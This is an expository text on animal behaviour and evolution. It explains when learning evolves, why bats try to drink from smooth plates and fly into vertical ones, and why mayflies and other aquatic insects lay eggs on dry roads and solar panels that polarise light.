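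An animal's threshold or desire can stay the same throughout its life or change through learning. A changing environment can favour learning, but it can also make experience out of date. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, therefore distinguished two properties of an environment. The fixity of the best action is how consistently the same action is best, and the reliability of experience is how well an animal's experience predicts which action will be best.

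In a simplified model, a fixed response is right with frequency f and a learned response is right with frequency e. If learning uses no resources and both responses gain equally from being right, the learned response does better when e > f. A learned response that is right 80 per cent of the time therefore beats a fixed response that is right 60 per cent of the time, but loses to one that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the learned response is right only half the time, the 60 per cent fixed response does better, even though the best action changes often. If learning uses time or energy, e has to exceed f by enough to make up for it.

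Such ideas are hard to test by comparing living species, because researchers have to make assumptions about an evolutionary past that they often cannot know (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*). Dunlap and Stephens avoided this problem by keeping populations of fruit flies for many generations in environments they had designed, then measuring what had evolved.

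*Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) explains the method. Researchers can offer flies two places to lay eggs, then rear a larger share of the eggs from one of them. In a hypothetical example, flies lay 126 eggs in one place and 138 in the other, and the researchers start the next generation with about 16 eggs from the first place and 34 from the second. An egg in the second place is about twice as likely to survive. The researchers decide which choices lead to more offspring, but unlike a pigeon breeder, they do not select individual flies for the trait they are studying.

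The 2009 experiment ran for 30 generations and varied both fixity and the reliability of experience. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that the two together determined whether learning evolved. According to Hollis and Guillette, in *Associative Learning in Insects*, learning evolved only where experience was more reliable than a fixed response. In some environments, learning reduced the flies' reproduction.

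A further experiment in the thesis, which Dunlap and Stephens published in 2014, tested which cues flies evolve to learn about. The environments covered every combination of the odour and colour reliabilities used. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable odours learned better about odours than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the reverse. Similar differences exist in animals not bred for the purpose. Rats readily connect an illness with an earlier taste, but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* attributes this to selection on the learning mechanism. An animal that learns therefore still relies on the past, because its ancestors' conditions shaped which cues it learns about easily.

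Other fly experiments have found that learning ability comes with disadvantages. Burnham and colleagues describe flies that had evolved to learn better but survived less well in competition with other flies. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), selection for better learning shortened the flies' lives. Flies from populations selected for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Learning also involves an initial period of poor performance, which a fixed response avoids.

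Hollis and Guillette raise a serious objection to this approach. If learning evolves only under special conditions, some insects should learn very little or not at all. Yet researchers have found learning in a wide range of insects, and Hollis and Guillette demonstrated it in antlion larvae, which sit and wait for prey and seemed very unlikely to learn. They propose that any nervous system can form simple associations, and that the models really describe when selection overrides this ability. The fly experiments are compatible with this proposal because they began with flies that could already learn. They are good evidence that selection changes how much flies learn and what they learn about, but they cannot show how learning first arose.

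Simulations suggest that how an animal learns can matter as much as whether it learns at all. In a model by John McNamara and colleagues, an animal tries to survive a winter of 500 steps. Conditions switch between good and sparse, but the animal can't see which they are. A risky food is better in good conditions and a safe food in sparse ones. The animal keeps a running value for each food, giving more weight to food it received when hungry, and chooses the food with the higher value. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, compared this learning rule with simpler ones over 100,000 simulated winters.

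| Rule | Survival with the original settings | Survival when the safe food is poorer and the animal can choose more often |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe food when possible | Almost 91% | About 70% |
| Switch according to the latest clear result from the risky food | Over 85% | About 74% |
| Learn a running value for each food | Just under 80% | About 5% |

With the original settings, the safe food was nearly always enough, so there was little to gain from learning. The learning rule did worse because it kept choosing the risky food for a while after good conditions had ended. When the safe food was poorer, an animal did better by responding to recent results, as long as it responded quickly. The slow learner nearly always starved. The two simpler rules work only if the animal already "knows" which food is safe. Selection can build in that knowledge if the same food stays safe over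 many generations. Dunlap and Stephens varied this kind of consistency.

Selection does not always produce the best of these arrangements. In the simulations of *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, some populations lost the ability to learn where keeping it might have raised their fitness. In some conditions, populations that had lost the ability evolved it again.

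### Following a cue, ignoring it or hedging

When a cue is very inaccurate, an animal may do best to ignore it. Xue and colleagues found in their calculations that following accurate cues was the better strategy, and they also examined the effect of making cues noisier. In their numerical example, the environment switches between three conditions, each with its own ideal body form or behaviour. Each individual receives its own noisy reading of the current condition and develops accordingly.

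If the readings were very noisy and a poor match to the environment did little harm, the best strategy was to ignore the cue and produce one compromise form in all conditions. If a poor match did great harm, the compromise did badly everywhere, and the best strategy was to use the noisy cue like a coin toss. Individuals with different readings developed different forms, so some of them suited whatever condition they were in. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Between these extremes, the best strategy changed gradually from one type to another.

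Hedging can outperform a strategy that leaves more offspring on average, because populations grow by multiplication. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely, and that a seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives either way. If all of a plant's seeds germinate, they leave two seeds each on average, but the line dies out in the first dry year. If half germinate each year, the number of seeds grows 2.5-fold in a wet year and halves in a dry one, so the line grows by a quarter over one year of each kind.

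Fawcett and colleagues explain that selection can also favour pessimism, because bad years strongly affect long-run growth. If conditions vary unpredictably between generations, animals should behave as though conditions were worse than they usually are. If conditions differ from place to place and persist for many generations, models predict optimism. Either bias could look irrational in a laboratory where conditions never change.

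The coin toss that Xue and colleagues describe protects a population only because the noise affects each individual independently. If a new lookalike gave every animal the same strong reading, they would all respond the same way, however much their ancestors' readings had varied.

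## Can bats tell a smooth plate from a pond?

To bats, a smooth metal plate lying flat on the floor closely resembles water. In 2010 the biologists Stefan Greif and Björn Siemers, of the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology in Germany, published experiments in which bats flew over such a plate. All 24 bats in the main test tried to drink from it, according to Atlas Obscura's *Echolocation and Its Discontents*.

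### The echo of still water

Bats lose a lot of water through their breath and their large wing membranes, and they replace it mainly by drinking, according to Russo, Cistrone and Jones (2012), in *Sensory Ecology of Water Detection by Bats*. They drink in flight, gliding low and touching the surface with the lower jaw. A bat therefore has to recognise water in the dark and judge its own height above the surface precisely to avoid crashing.

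Bats find water by echolocation, making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. Rough ground scatters a call in many directions, so some of the sound returns to the bat from the ground ahead. Still water reflects the call as a mirror reflects light. Sound that hits the surface at an angle bounces away from the bat, and only sound that goes straight down comes back. The cue for water is therefore a strong echo from directly below and no echo from the surface ahead.

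According to *Ears tuned to water* (Max Planck Society, 2010), no other large surface in nature is smooth enough to produce this pattern. The cue's reliability in the bats' ancestral environment was therefore close to 1. It was probably not exactly 1, because a frozen pond can also be smooth, but many bats hibernate through the months when ponds freeze.

### Metal, wood and plastic

Greif and Siemers put a smooth plate and a textured plate with small ridges, both of the same material, in a large flight room and watched the bats in dim red light. They tested metal, wood and plastic. The bats ignored the textured plates. Greater mouse-eared bats, Daubenton's bats and greater horseshoe bats tried to drink from the smooth plates in all three materials, though some made slightly fewer attempts on wood. Schreiber's bats tried to drink up to 100 times in ten minutes. The researchers then tested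 one bat from each of 11 other species on metal, and every one tried to drink, which brought the total to 15 species from three families. A single bat cannot show how common the behaviour is within its species, but the fact that all 11 tried to drink suggests that it is widespread among insect-eating bats.

The bats tried to drink from the smooth plates even though the plates looked, smelled and felt unlike water. Some landed on the plate by accident, took off, circled a few times and tried again. When Greif and Siemers put the plate on a garden table, bats flew partly underneath it and then tried to drink from the top, although a pond has no air beneath it.

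The other senses had some influence. In complete darkness, attempts rose from 100 to 160 per ten minutes, so seeing the plate had been preventing more than a third of them. The likelihood ratios of the two cues may explain why sight had no greater effect. Russo and colleagues point out that the colour of water varies with its depth, its plants and the particles in it, and that bats can see colour only when there is enough light. For most of the night, the echo would have been much better evidence of water.

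In his doctoral thesis, *Sensory Ecology of Bats around Bodies of Water*, Greif (2015) tested the opposite error of ignoring real water. He led bats to expect water in one place and then removed the echo pattern. They did not drink there, either in the laboratory or in a desert in Israel, so neither memory of the place nor smell was enough. But they would try to drink in a new place if it had the right echo.

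### What the young bats establish

All 15 species share the response, but each bat could learn it from its first few drinks rather than inherit it, if still water is the only large smooth surface that wild bats meet. To test this, Greif and Siemers took six young Geoffroy's bats and their mothers from a cave before the young had ever flown, and kept them in captivity until the young could fly. National Geographic's *How bats find water and why metal confuses them* reports that five of the six then tried to drink from a smooth metal plate but not from a textured one. According to the Max Planck Society, they did so the first time they met a smooth surface.

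These bats had never encountered a pond or river, so they could not have learned the cue by drinking from one. That is good evidence that the response is innate, in the sense that it appears without practice. It could still depend on other experience, because the young bats had presumably heard plenty of calls and echoes in the cave and may have needed these to recognise a smooth surface at all. The sample was also small and came from one species.

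An innate response can still change with experience, as the courtship response of male cichlid fish does. The adult bats in the flight room had presumably drunk from real water many times, but they still responded to metal. Drinking from ponds would not teach a bat to distrust the echo, because at a pond the echo always comes from water.

### Perspex over cattle troughs

Captive bats can't fly off to another pond, so Russo and colleagues studied free bats in a national park in the Italian Apennines, where hundreds of bats drink from cattle troughs every night. At two sites, they covered one of two adjoining troughs with a transparent sheet of Perspex, an acrylic plastic, just above the water. At a third site, they covered half of one long trough. They filmed for an hour after the first bat arrived, then repeated the experiment with the other trough or the other half covered.

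They counted 1,484 drinking attempts by 299 bats on the Perspex and 407 drinking events by 287 bats on the water. They report averages of 5.4 attempts per bat on Perspex and 1.4 on water. (The totals give about 5.0 attempts per bat on Perspex, so the published average presumably gives some groups more weight than others.) The bats belonged to 11 species, six of which Greif and Siemers had not tested.

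Bats made more attempts to drink from the Perspex, but a bat that has had a drink has less reason to try again, so the number of bats at each surface is better evidence of preference. If bats could tell Perspex from water as they approached, more should have gone to the water, but the two surfaces drew almost equal numbers. Habit could have hidden a weak preference, because most bats came from the same side and used the first trough they reached, whether it held Perspex or water.

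The bats might also have been hunting or inspecting a strange object. Zsebok, Kroll and colleagues explain in *Trawling bats exploit an echo-acoustic ground effect* (2013) that smooth water is a good place to hunt, because it reflects little background noise and strengthens the echo from anything on the surface. Russo and colleagues therefore compared the calls of barbastelle bats during 15 approaches to water and 15 to Perspex. The calls followed the same pattern over both surfaces and lacked the very rapid burst that a bat makes just before catching an insect. Calls over Perspex were slightly shorter and closer together, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance, and a larger sample might have confirmed them. The video is stronger evidence that the bats were trying to drink, since it showed them touching the Perspex just as they touched water when drinking.

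Transparent Perspex leaves the colour of the water visible, so the bats could have relied on sight as well as sound. To check this, the researchers used a black sheet, which looked clearly different from the water beside it even in dim light. The share of bats that approached the covered side did not differ significantly between the black and transparent sheets, though with only three sites, this comparison could have missed a moderate effect. But on nights with the black sheet, a larger share of bats approached it when there was more light, the opposite of what we would expect if its colour put them off. Russo and colleagues speculate that the bats could see others making repeated attempts at the Perspex and joined them.

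### Why the bats gave up sooner

Most bats at the troughs gave up on the Perspex after fewer than ten attempts to drink, although one whiskered bat made 45. Those that moved to the uncovered trough changed course markedly and did not seem to be sampling surfaces at random. Russo and colleagues conclude that repeated failure led the bats to disregard the water-like echo.

Failure alone can't explain the difference from the laboratory, where bats failed far more often and kept trying. The free bats also had real water next to the Perspex and could fly to other drinking places they knew. In the flight room, Greif and Siemers provided real water only after removing the plate, so a thirsty bat had no better option than to try again. The field study may also have underestimated persistence, because the researchers would have counted a bat that left and came back later as a new bat.

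A bat may try five times to drink from a plastic plate, even though it meets hard plastic on the first attempt, partly because smooth surfaces have so reliably been water. Suppose that only one smooth surface in a million is not water, and that a bat fails to get a mouthful on one pass in ten over real water. Each failed pass is then ten times as likely over a lookalike as over water, so it multiplies the odds of a lookalike by ten. After five failures in a row, the chance that the surface is not water is still only about 9 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent after six failures and 91 per cent after seven. These figures are invented, so their resemblance to the field results is not evidence that bats reason this way. But they show that an animal could reasonably keep trying after several failures if its cue had hardly ever been wrong. They can't explain 100 attempts, and they leave out the feel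 of the plastic. A bat that gave much weight to touch should have recognised at once that the plate was not water.

### A plate with strings on it

In *Mitigating the deceptive effects of smooth surfaces*, Abdul Rahman, Firtha and colleagues (2024) studied bats at a small pond in Budapest over 33 evenings. They covered most of the pond with leaves, leaving an area of one metre by two with either open water or a black plastic plate. On a typical night, bats drank on 32 per cent of their passes over the water and tried to drink on 21 per cent of their passes over the smooth plate. This difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison covered only six nights with water and five with the smooth plate, so the bats may have been somewhat less willing to use the plate.

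The researchers then attached parallel strings to the plate, 20 centimetres apart. Strings only a quarter of a millimetre thick significantly reduced the share of passes on which bats tried to drink. No bat tried when the strings were 2.5 millimetres thick, or when half-millimetre strings were laid in a crossed pattern. The strings return echoes from the surface ahead of the bat, which a pond would not. Bats can therefore detect something as fine as a thread, but a bare plate returns no echo that would distinguish it from water.

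### Walls that sound like open air

During the 2010 experiments, Greif leaned one of the smooth plates against a wall to get it out of the way, and sometimes heard a bat fly into it. *Acoustic mirrors as sensory traps for bats* (Greif, Zsebők and colleagues, 2017) describes a follow-up experiment with 21 greater mouse-eared bats in a dark flight room. Nineteen of them hit a smooth vertical plate at least once in their first 15 minutes, and none tried to drink from it, according to the Max Planck Society's *Glass fronts can be acoustic illusions for bats* (2017). When the researchers laid the plate on the ground, no bat collided with it and 13 tried to drink.

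The plate reflects sound the same way in both positions. When a bat approaches a smooth wall at an angle, its calls bounce away and no echo comes back, as in open air. The felt-covered walls on either side did return echoes, so the plate seemed to be a gap between them. A call hits the plate squarely and returns only when the bat is right beside it, which is often too late for the bat to turn.

Nature News' *Bats slam into buildings because they can't 'see' them* (2017) gives an average of about 20 trials per bat, and Atlas Obscura reports that 22.8 per cent of flights to the end of the tunnel with the plate ended in a collision. At that rate, a bat making 20 flights would almost certainly hit the plate at least once. The finding that 19 of 21 bats hit it therefore partly reflects how many flights each bat made, and the collision rate per flight is a better measure of the danger.

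A bat can detect the vertical plate if it takes enough time. Bats that collided with the plate had made fewer calls and spent less time in front of it than bats that avoided it. Extra calls over a horizontal plate would not help in the same way, because each echo would be the same as one from a pond.

Greif's team also put smooth vertical plates near wild colonies and recorded collisions there. *Why bats crash into windows* (Thompson, 2017) describes these collisions as evidence that the effect occurs in more natural settings. No bat was hurt in the flight room, which was too small for fast flight, but a bat that hits a glass building at full speed may be.

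### How much harm do smooth surfaces do?

Abdul Rahman and colleagues write that data on the consequences of false water are lacking. The trough experiment suggests that the harm is small when real water is nearby. Bats repeated their attempts every two or three seconds, so an average visit to the Perspex would have wasted less than 20 seconds, and the bat that tried 45 times would have lost about two minutes. The loss could be greater in a desert where smooth panels cover far more ground than water does. Abdul Rahman and colleagues raise this possibility for solar farms, but nobody seems to have tested it.

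Recent work on solar farms has measured bat activity, not whether bats try to drink from the panels. For *Solar fields in farmlands, their impact on bat presence and activity* (2026), Tavernier, Nuijten and colleagues recorded bats at six solar fields in the Netherlands and at two kinds of grassland near each. All seven species or groups of species were less active at the solar fields. The researchers mention that panels may attract thirsty bats, as well as water insects, by resembling a lake. Lower activity doesn't support the idea that panels attract large numbers of bats, but it doesn't rule out that the bats that come try to drink. The detectors stood at the edges of the fields and recorded calls, so they could not show what bats did above the panels. Researchers at the University of Bristol think solar farms probably affect bats more indirectly, for example by reducing the plants that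 insects feed on.

Collisions are more clearly harmful, but their number is uncertain. Volunteers who collected dead birds around a large glass convention centre in Chicago also reported at least 107 dead bats between 1972 and 2003, or three to four a year. The count covers only one building and does not show why the bats hit it. Popular Science's *Bats’ echolocation has one major blind spot* described data on such collisions as "rare to nonexistent".

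Wind turbines kill many more bats, but the smooth-surface echo may contribute little to these deaths. *Bats flying through a Y-maze are visually attracted to wind turbine surfaces* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that sight is one reason bats approach turbines.

The most worrying evidence comes from Australia's critically endangered southern bent-winged bat. In *Trauma found to be a significant cause of death*, Holz, Stent and colleagues (2020) examined 27 dead bats and found that physical injury was the most common cause of death. Most of the fatal injuries occurred at one site, where fencing and other structures stood around an important breeding cave. Managers have since taken steps to reduce deaths from these structures. The bats may have hit some of them for reasons unrelated to smoothness, but Abdul Rahman and colleagues cite a 2018 conference report that bats of this species,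 especially young ones, frequently collided with a metal plate.

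## Why do mayflies lay their eggs on dry roads?

Mayflies recognise water by the horizontally polarised light that its smooth surface reflects. A dry asphalt road can reflect the same kind of light, so mayflies can mistake it for a stream. Females lay thousands of eggs on such roads, where the eggs dry out and die. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) identified the polarised-light cue in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*

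### Polarised light as a cue for water

Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. Direct sunlight is unpolarised, meaning it vibrates equally in all the directions this allows. Polarised light vibrates more strongly in one direction than in the others. Many insects can see the difference, but people can barely detect it without a filter.

Water polarises light because it reflects horizontal vibrations best. Incoming light makes electric charges in the water vibrate, and the vibrating charges produce the reflected light. A charge gives off no light along the line of its own vibration. When light strikes water at about 53 degrees from the vertical, which is called Brewster's angle, the part of the light that is not horizontal makes the charges vibrate along the very line that the reflected ray would take. The water therefore reflects none of that part, but it still reflects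 about 8 per cent of the horizontal part. (Polarising sunglasses cut the glare from the sea by blocking horizontal vibrations.)

For light like this, the degree of polarisation is

d = (H − V)/(H + V)

where H is the amount of light vibrating horizontally and V is the amount vibrating at right angles to that. Unpolarised light has a d of 0 per cent and fully polarised light a d of 100 per cent. Most water falls short of 100 per cent because some light enters it and comes back up, and this returning light is vertically polarised. Suppose that the surface sends an insect 8 units of horizontal light and no vertical light. If a pale stream bed adds 2 horizontal units and 3 vertical ones, d falls from 100 per cent to (10 − 3)/(10 + 3), or 54 per cent. A dark bed absorbs the light instead, so dark, calm water polarises most strongly.

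More than 300 species of aquatic insects fly towards horizontally polarised light when they search for water, according to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026). *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018) describes this cue as highly reliable and almost unique to water. It reports that light reflected from natural waters usually has a degree of polarisation of about 30 to 80 per cent, and that light reflected from land has less.

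Some natural surfaces also looked like water to insects. Kriska and colleagues point to the tar pits of Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, which trapped water insects during the ice ages, probably because the tar polarised light strongly. But tar pits are rare, and an insect that flew to polarised light would nearly always have found water.

### Mayflies over a road near Budapest

Mayflies spend most of their lives in water as larvae and live only briefly as winged adults. In May and June of 1996 and 1997, Kriska and colleagues watched six species at a mountain creek near Budapest, where an asphalt road runs within a few metres of the water. Around sunset, males gathered in swarms and females flew through them to mate. The females then either returned to the creek or landed on the road and laid their eggs, in packets of 6,000 to 9,000.

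Female mayflies laid their eggs on completely dry asphalt, and all six species studied behaved over the road as they did over water. Females zigzagged just above the surface and dipped down to touch it, and males touched it too. The insects preferred smooth, dark patches of asphalt, and a female flying over one would turn back suddenly when she reached its edge. Entomologists already knew that mayflies gathered over roads, and generally assumed that the insects used the road as a landmark for finding mates. They attributed the egg-laying to the shine of wet asphalt. Neither explanation accounts for these eggs, because mayflies do not normally lay on their landmarks and the road was dry.

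To find out what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, each one metre by two, and changed their positions at random. They counted how many mayflies landed on a 10-by-10-centimetre patch of each sheet in 30 seconds. At the peak of one evening, 166 mayflies of the species *Rhithrogena semicolorata* landed on the patch of shiny black plastic, and the insects hit the plastic so hard and so often that it sounded like rain. None landed on shiny white plastic or aluminium foil.

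The table combines the counts for this species over three evenings with measurements of the light that each surface reflected.

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Landings for every 100 on shiny black plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | 100 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | 4 |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | 2 |
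| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | Less than 1 |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | 1 |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Not counted |
| Wet asphalt | 39 | 51% | Not counted |

Darkness alone does not explain the landings, because matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic and attracted almost no mayflies. Most of those on the cloths and foil were mating pairs that had dropped there by accident. The mayflies were not simply flying towards bright surfaces either, since the brightest ones attracted hardly any. The test surfaces did not differ in temperature, so warmth does not explain why the mayflies chose the plastic. (The road was warmer than the creek, and this kept the mayflies active there for about 15 minutes longer.) Smell is also unlikely, because the black and white plastic were the same material.

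The researchers could move a swarm by slowly carrying the black plastic sheet through the air, as long as they held it level. When they held it upright, so that it no longer reflected horizontally polarised light, the mayflies ignored it. Mayflies netted over the plastic and released on another surface flew back to the plastic. Once the evening's swarming was over, mayflies settled to rest on all the surfaces equally. The other materials therefore didn't repel them in general, and they preferred black plastic only for mating and egg-laying.

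These experiments have two limits. First, the black plastic was both dark and very shiny, and no other surface combined the two to the same degree. Dark, smooth surfaces always polarise light, so an experiment with sheets cannot fully separate the effect of polarisation from the effect of being dark and shiny. A later experiment on the Danube used filters to separate them. Second, the researchers didn't test a sheet of water alongside the plastic, so the counts show that the black plastic was more attractive than the road, but not that the road was more attractive than the creek.

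Kriska and colleagues argue that a dry road could attract mayflies more strongly than a creek because the road gives a steadier signal. They mapped polarisation across the creek's surface rather than giving a single average. Polarisation was high only where the water reflected light from the sky, and ripples made it vary from spot to spot. Trees hid much of the creek from the sky, while the road lay open and reflected horizontally polarised light along its whole length.

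The percentages in the table hold only for one angle of view, 70 degrees from the vertical. Smooth asphalt can polarise light almost completely near its own Brewster's angle. *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) reports measurements beside the same creek of 13 per cent polarisation for the road and 80 per cent for shiny black plastic. Comparing surfaces within one study is therefore safer than comparing them between studies.

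### A lamp-lit bridge over the Danube

A road bridge crosses the Danube at Tahitótfalu in northern Hungary, with lamps about 20 metres above the water. For two weeks in late summer, millions of *Ephoron virgo* mayflies swarm around these lamps. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) reports that 99 per cent of the dead mayflies sampled from the road were female.

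After mating, the females fly upstream before they lay, which makes up for the current carrying their eggs and larvae downstream. They probably stay on course by following the strip of polarised light that the river reflects. The bridge interrupts this strip, because its shadow and mirror image on the water polarise light only weakly. Females gather in front of the gap, where the bridge's lamps draw most of them upwards. They circle the lamps in swarms several metres long, and where a swarm touches the road, females land on the asphalt, lay their eggs and soon die. The asphalt misleads them as the lamps did, because it reflects the lamplight with strong horizontal polarisation.

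Szaz and colleagues tested the two cues separately near the bridge. From the bank, they shone a torch at females flying over the middle of the river. The light passed through a polarising filter and a sheet of tracing paper, which removes polarisation. The beam was horizontally polarised when the filter was on the outside, and unpolarised but equally bright when the paper was on the outside. The polarised beam attracted five to ten times as many mayflies on average, depending on the night. Darkness, shine and temperature could not have caused this difference, so it is better evidence for polarisation than the choice between plastic and cloth. The unpolarised beam also attracted some mayflies, which supports the idea that the lamps lure them off the river.

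The evidence for the order of events is more indirect. At an unlit bridge, females of another mayfly species stopped in front of the gap in the same way, but stayed low and laid their eggs in the river. This suggests that lamps change what the females do next, though the two species might also behave differently. Szaz and colleagues proposed putting smaller lamps low over the water to keep the females there.

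Szaz and colleagues concluded that the brightness of the light, as well as its polarisation, guided the females. As the night went on, a layer of white bodies and yellow eggs several centimetres thick built up under the lamps. This layer did not polarise light, yet females continued to land on it.

Lamps and polarised light together can attract far more insects than the catches from each alone would suggest. For *Phototaxis and polarotaxis hand in hand*, Boda, Horváth and colleagues (2014) laid out shiny plastic and matt canvas near a Hungarian marsh, with and without lamps above them. Over five nights, they caught the following numbers of water beetles and water bugs.

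| | Matt black canvas | Shiny black plastic |
|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 13 | 8,510 |
| Lamp above | 7,922 | 29,682 |

The lamp alone and the plastic alone caught a total of 16,432 insects, a little over half as many as they caught when used together. The lamp may draw insects from far away, which then notice the plastic. It may also make the plastic's signal brighter, since an unlit sheet has only faint light from the night sky to reflect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

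Two polarising surfaces can also affect mayflies in sequence. At the creek near Budapest, Egri and colleagues saw females of *Ephemera danica* leave the water at a small bridge and fly 500 to 1,000 metres along the road, as they normally would upstream. The researchers placed black trays of oil on the road at 20, 40 and 60 metres from the bridge. The trays caught 93, 30 and 5 mayflies, nearly all of them female. The nearest tray may have caught insects that would otherwise have reached the others, but landings on dry plastic sheets, which trapped nothing, also became less frequent farther along the road. Egri and colleagues suggest that weak polarisation is enough to make a female follow a surface, while strong polarisation, such as that from a dark parked car, makes her lay her eggs on it.

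### Why a lookalike can be more attractive than water

A supernormal stimulus is an object that draws a stronger response than the natural target does. Black plastic and glass may be supernormal stimuli for aquatic insects, because they can polarise more than 95 per cent of the light they reflect. To find out how insects respond to polarisation beyond the natural range, Robertson and colleagues put trays of oil beside five rivers in New York State. White, grey and black paint gave the trays degrees of polarisation of 16, 28, 51, 87 and 99 per cent. Values of 28 and 51 per cent are typical of water, while 87 and 99 per cent are typical of artificial surfaces.

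The trays caught 6,720 aquatic flies. In all seven families common enough to analyse, catches generally rose with polarisation and were highest when it exceeded the range found in natural water. However, trays 10 metres from the river caught fewer biting midges and long-legged flies at 99 per cent polarisation than at 87 per cent. The more polarising trays were also darker, so darkness could have contributed to the larger catches, although matt black cloth did little to attract mayflies.

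Selection could have favoured insects that preferred the more polarised of two surfaces for two reasons. Insects that landed on weakly polarising ground lost their eggs, so those that required a stronger signal left more offspring. Stronger polarisation may also have indicated better water. Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* that it can be a sign of deeper or calmer water.

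Attraction could keep rising with polarisation up to 100 per cent, or it could peak at 80 per cent and then fall. If no natural surface exceeds 80 per cent, both versions of the preference lead to the same choices, so selection cannot favour the one with a limit. The lookers and testers also made the same choices at the ancestral pools, but here the safer strategy need not use any extra time or energy.

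This reasoning explains why insects may lack protection against very strong polarisation, but not why such polarisation attracts them more. Selection would not have favoured a response that kept rising over one that levelled off at 80 per cent. To explain the continued rise, we also need to know how nervous systems extend a response to unfamiliar stimuli.

Ethologists found many cases in which an animal preferred a feature in a more extreme form than its natural target offers. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. Male grayling butterflies chased black paper models more readily than brown ones, although the females are brown.

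The best-known example comes from Western Australia, where the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, shiny and brown, with small pits in their wing cases. The bottles were also shiny and brown, but larger, and rows of small bumps near the base caught the light in a similar way to the pits. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, six males mounted them and did not leave unless someone removed them. Ants attacked one beetle while it was on a bottle. A wine bottle of a different shade of brown attracted no males, so being large and brown was not enough to attract them. The observations show that a bottle can trigger mating behaviour, but not that males prefer bottles to females, because Gwynne and Rentz did not offer them a choice between the two.

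Animals can also learn such preferences. The psychologist Harley Hanson (1959) gave pigeons food for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at one of 555. When he later showed them a range of colours, they pecked most at about 540 nanometres, farther from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. A standard explanation is that the pigeons learn both to approach the rewarded colour and to avoid the unrewarded one. The avoidance also weakens their response to similar colours, including the rewarded one, so they respond most to a colour farther from the unrewarded one.

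Learned peak shift is a poor explanation for the mayflies' behaviour. A female lays once and dies, so she cannot compare the results of laying on different surfaces. But selection can have a similar effect over many generations if females that laid on weakly polarising ground lost their eggs. In a long-lived bird, either learning or selection could produce a preference for a giant egg, and we cannot tell which from the preference alone.

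Systems that learn or evolve to tell things apart may generally extend their responses beyond the natural range of stimuli. The biologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak (1993) evolved simple simulated neural networks to recognise a male bird with a long tail. The networks then responded more strongly to some new patterns than to the ones they had evolved to recognise. A mayfly's nervous system might do the same if it adds up evidence for water and selection has not favoured a limit.

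The history of selection still matters. Mayflies did not flock to the aluminium foil, although it was more than four times as bright as the black plastic, so stronger stimulation of just any kind is not enough to attract them. Selection seems to have determined which feature mayflies respond to and whether they prefer more or less of it, while the way nervous systems work explains why the preference continues beyond anything their ancestors met. Experiments have not yet separated these contributions in mayflies. Researchers would have to compare responses to features that varied in only one useful direction with responses to features for which both extremes were harmful.

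### Solar panels and mayfly populations

Solar panels are dark and smooth and can polarise nearly all the light they reflect. A review by the French Fondation pour la recherche sur la biodiversité (2026) found four studies of how changing the surface of panels affects aquatic insects. In a 2010 study, panels with white borders around their cells were 10 to 26 times less attractive than panels without them, although the borders covered only 1.8 per cent of the dark surface. The review rated that study as having a strong risk of bias. A better-rated 2020 experiment with simulated panels found that white lines one to five millimetres wide reduced catches of most groups by more than 80 per cent. None of the four studies took place in a working solar park, so they don't show how well the lines work across whole fields of panels.

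Forgan and colleagues tested whether such thin lines have a surprisingly large effect because they divide the surface into small pieces or because they reduce its overall polarisation. They painted white lines on black trays beside the Shenandoah River in Virginia. Some patterns divided the black area completely, while others covered the same area without dividing it. Lines covering 2.2 per cent of the tray reduced the catch of long-legged flies by 58 per cent, whether or not they divided the surface. For the other aquatic flies, dividing the surface reduced catches at 2.2 per cent coverage but increased them at 6.5 per cent, which neither explanation predicts.

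The result for long-legged flies makes sense if their eyes blend the light from the whole tray, because white paint reflects much more light than black. If it reflected 20 times as much, white lines covering 2.2 per cent of the tray would supply about 31 per cent of the reflected light. If the black area had a polarisation of 95 per cent, the average for the tray would then fall to about 66 per cent, back within the range of natural water. These figures are only illustrative, but a thin line could remove much of the exaggerated signal in this way.

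Not all aquatic insects respond to polarisation as strongly as mayflies do. Dragonflies sometimes lay eggs on car bonnets, and *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators* describes dragonflies and damselflies trying to lay on plastic sheets in Swiss strawberry fields. But when Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues put strongly and weakly polarising trays beside water at four localities in Mexico, many local species never used them, and none of the four most common visitors clearly preferred the strongly polarising trays. The study is weak evidence about where females lay, because it recorded only 136 insects, nearly all of them male, and every tray had wooden perches that could have attracted males regardless of polarisation.

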